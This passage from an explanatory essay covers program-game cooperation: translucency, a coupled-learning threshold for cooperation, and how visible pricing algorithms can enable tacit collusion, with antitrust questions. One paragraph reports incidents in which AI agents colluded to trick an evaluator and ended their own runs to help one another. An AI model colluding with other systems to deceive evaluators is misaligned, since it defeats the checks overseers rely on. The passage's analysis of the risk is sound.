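But players in those experiments are anonymous and can't give themselves away. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring habits of belief from everyday life into the laboratory, where the habits are arguably out of place. The published version (Capraro and Halpern 2016) cites evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. It also cites an experiment in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. This fits the theory,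 since a player who has already chosen can't react to anything.

However, translucency isn't the only possible explanation for the evidence. Capraro and Halpern did not measure *α* directly, and they acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off, explains the same patterns in the games they study. A false belief in translucency could also disappear with experience, whereas a program that actually reacts would give players an accurate reason to cooperate.

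### Behaviour that depends on both players' parameters

Todorov and colleagues consider programs that respond to each other gradually. Each designer chooses a number, *θ*<sub>Row</sub> or *θ*<sub>Column</sub>, and Row's program cooperates with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*<sub>Row</sub> + *γθ*<sub>Column</sub>)</sup>).

Column's probability has the same form with the numbers swapped. The coupling *γ* measures how strongly each program responds to the other designer's number, and at *γ* = 0 neither program responds to the other.

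Suppose both numbers start near 0, so that each program cooperates about half the time, and each designer keeps adjusting their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting against a cooperator and *S* from cooperating against a defector. If Row's designer raises *θ*<sub>Row</sub> slightly, Row's probability of cooperating rises by a small amount and Column's rises by *γ* times that amount. The first change affects Row's payoff at the rate (*R* + *S* − *T* − *P*)/2 and the second at the rate (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)/2. As long as the second rate is positive, learning moves towards cooperation when *γ* is above

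*γ*\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

For Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma, this ratio is (3 + 1 − 2 − 0)/(2 + 3 − 1 − 0) = ½, so the other program must again respond at least half as strongly as one's own.

Only some stag hunts have a threshold of zero or below, which makes cooperation attractive without any coupling. Todorov and colleagues say this of the stag hunt without qualification. The top of the fraction is positive whenever *T* + *P* is greater than *R* + *S*. Hunting hare then earns more than hunting stag against a partner who is equally likely to do either, and game theorists call hare the risk-dominant choice. In the earlier stag hunt, the threshold is (2 + 2 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 2 − 2 − 0) = ⅓, so learners with a weaker coupling drift towards hare. In the paper's own example, hunting hare is worth only 1 if both do it, so neither choice is risk-dominant and the threshold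 is exactly 0.

The threshold describes only the direction in which learning starts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43, so with a coupling of 0.7, learning starts towards cooperation. But if the numbers can range from −5 to 5, the cooperative corner where both are 5 isn't an equilibrium at this coupling. If Row's designer switched to −5, Row would cooperate 18% of the time and Column 82%, and Row's average payoff would be 3.94 instead of 3. With a coupling of 1.5, the cooperative corner is an equilibrium.

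These programs also respond to each other only because that behavior is built into the model. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond, those that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached cooperative outcomes, but those that started with no response didn't reliably develop one.

### When outsiders want less cooperation

Two sellers who keep their prices high are also cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but at the buyer's expense. They can't sustain high prices if each seller's program reacts to the other's price cuts less than half the time, so the buyer benefits when the programs see little of each other.

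Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude. They cite reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. These agents weren't playing a program game, so the incidents don't test the theory.

Theory suggests that visible algorithms can lead to collusion in markets. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a while, may discover each other's algorithms, and can then revise their own. Under certain conditions, collusion is inevitable in this model.

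More sellers make collusion harder, unlike in the public goods game. In Capraro and Halpern's model of price competition, the cheapest seller gets the whole market. If the highest possible price is 100 and the lowest is 20, a seller has reason to hold out for 100 only if they think there is at least a 20% chance that all the others will too. With ten sellers, that requires 84% confidence in each of the other nine.

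*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) studies an intermediary that observes demand or costs and chooses what to tell competing firms so as to maximise their joint profit. The intermediary does best by hiding some of what it knows, which makes prices rigid and sometimes pushes them above the monopoly level. The information it shares is about the market, not the firms' programs, so a regulator who only stopped firms from reading each other's code would not stop this information sharing.

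Reducing the amount of information may not be enough either. Two sellers can sustain high prices if they learn only whether they use the same program, and they could learn that by buying it from the same supplier. Depending on the answer to the proof-length question, the eight programs might cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, which is another reason not to rely on a numerical limit.

Antitrust law might not stop such collusion. Sethi (2026) writes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that most scholars think it can't be used against algorithms that collude without an agreement between the firms. Sethi disagrees, arguing that the reasons for tolerating firms that merely watch and match each other's prices don't apply to algorithms.

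A regulator could inspect pricing programs in confidence. A rule that made all pricing code public would also help buyers detect collusion, but it would give sellers everything they need to use copy-matching programs.
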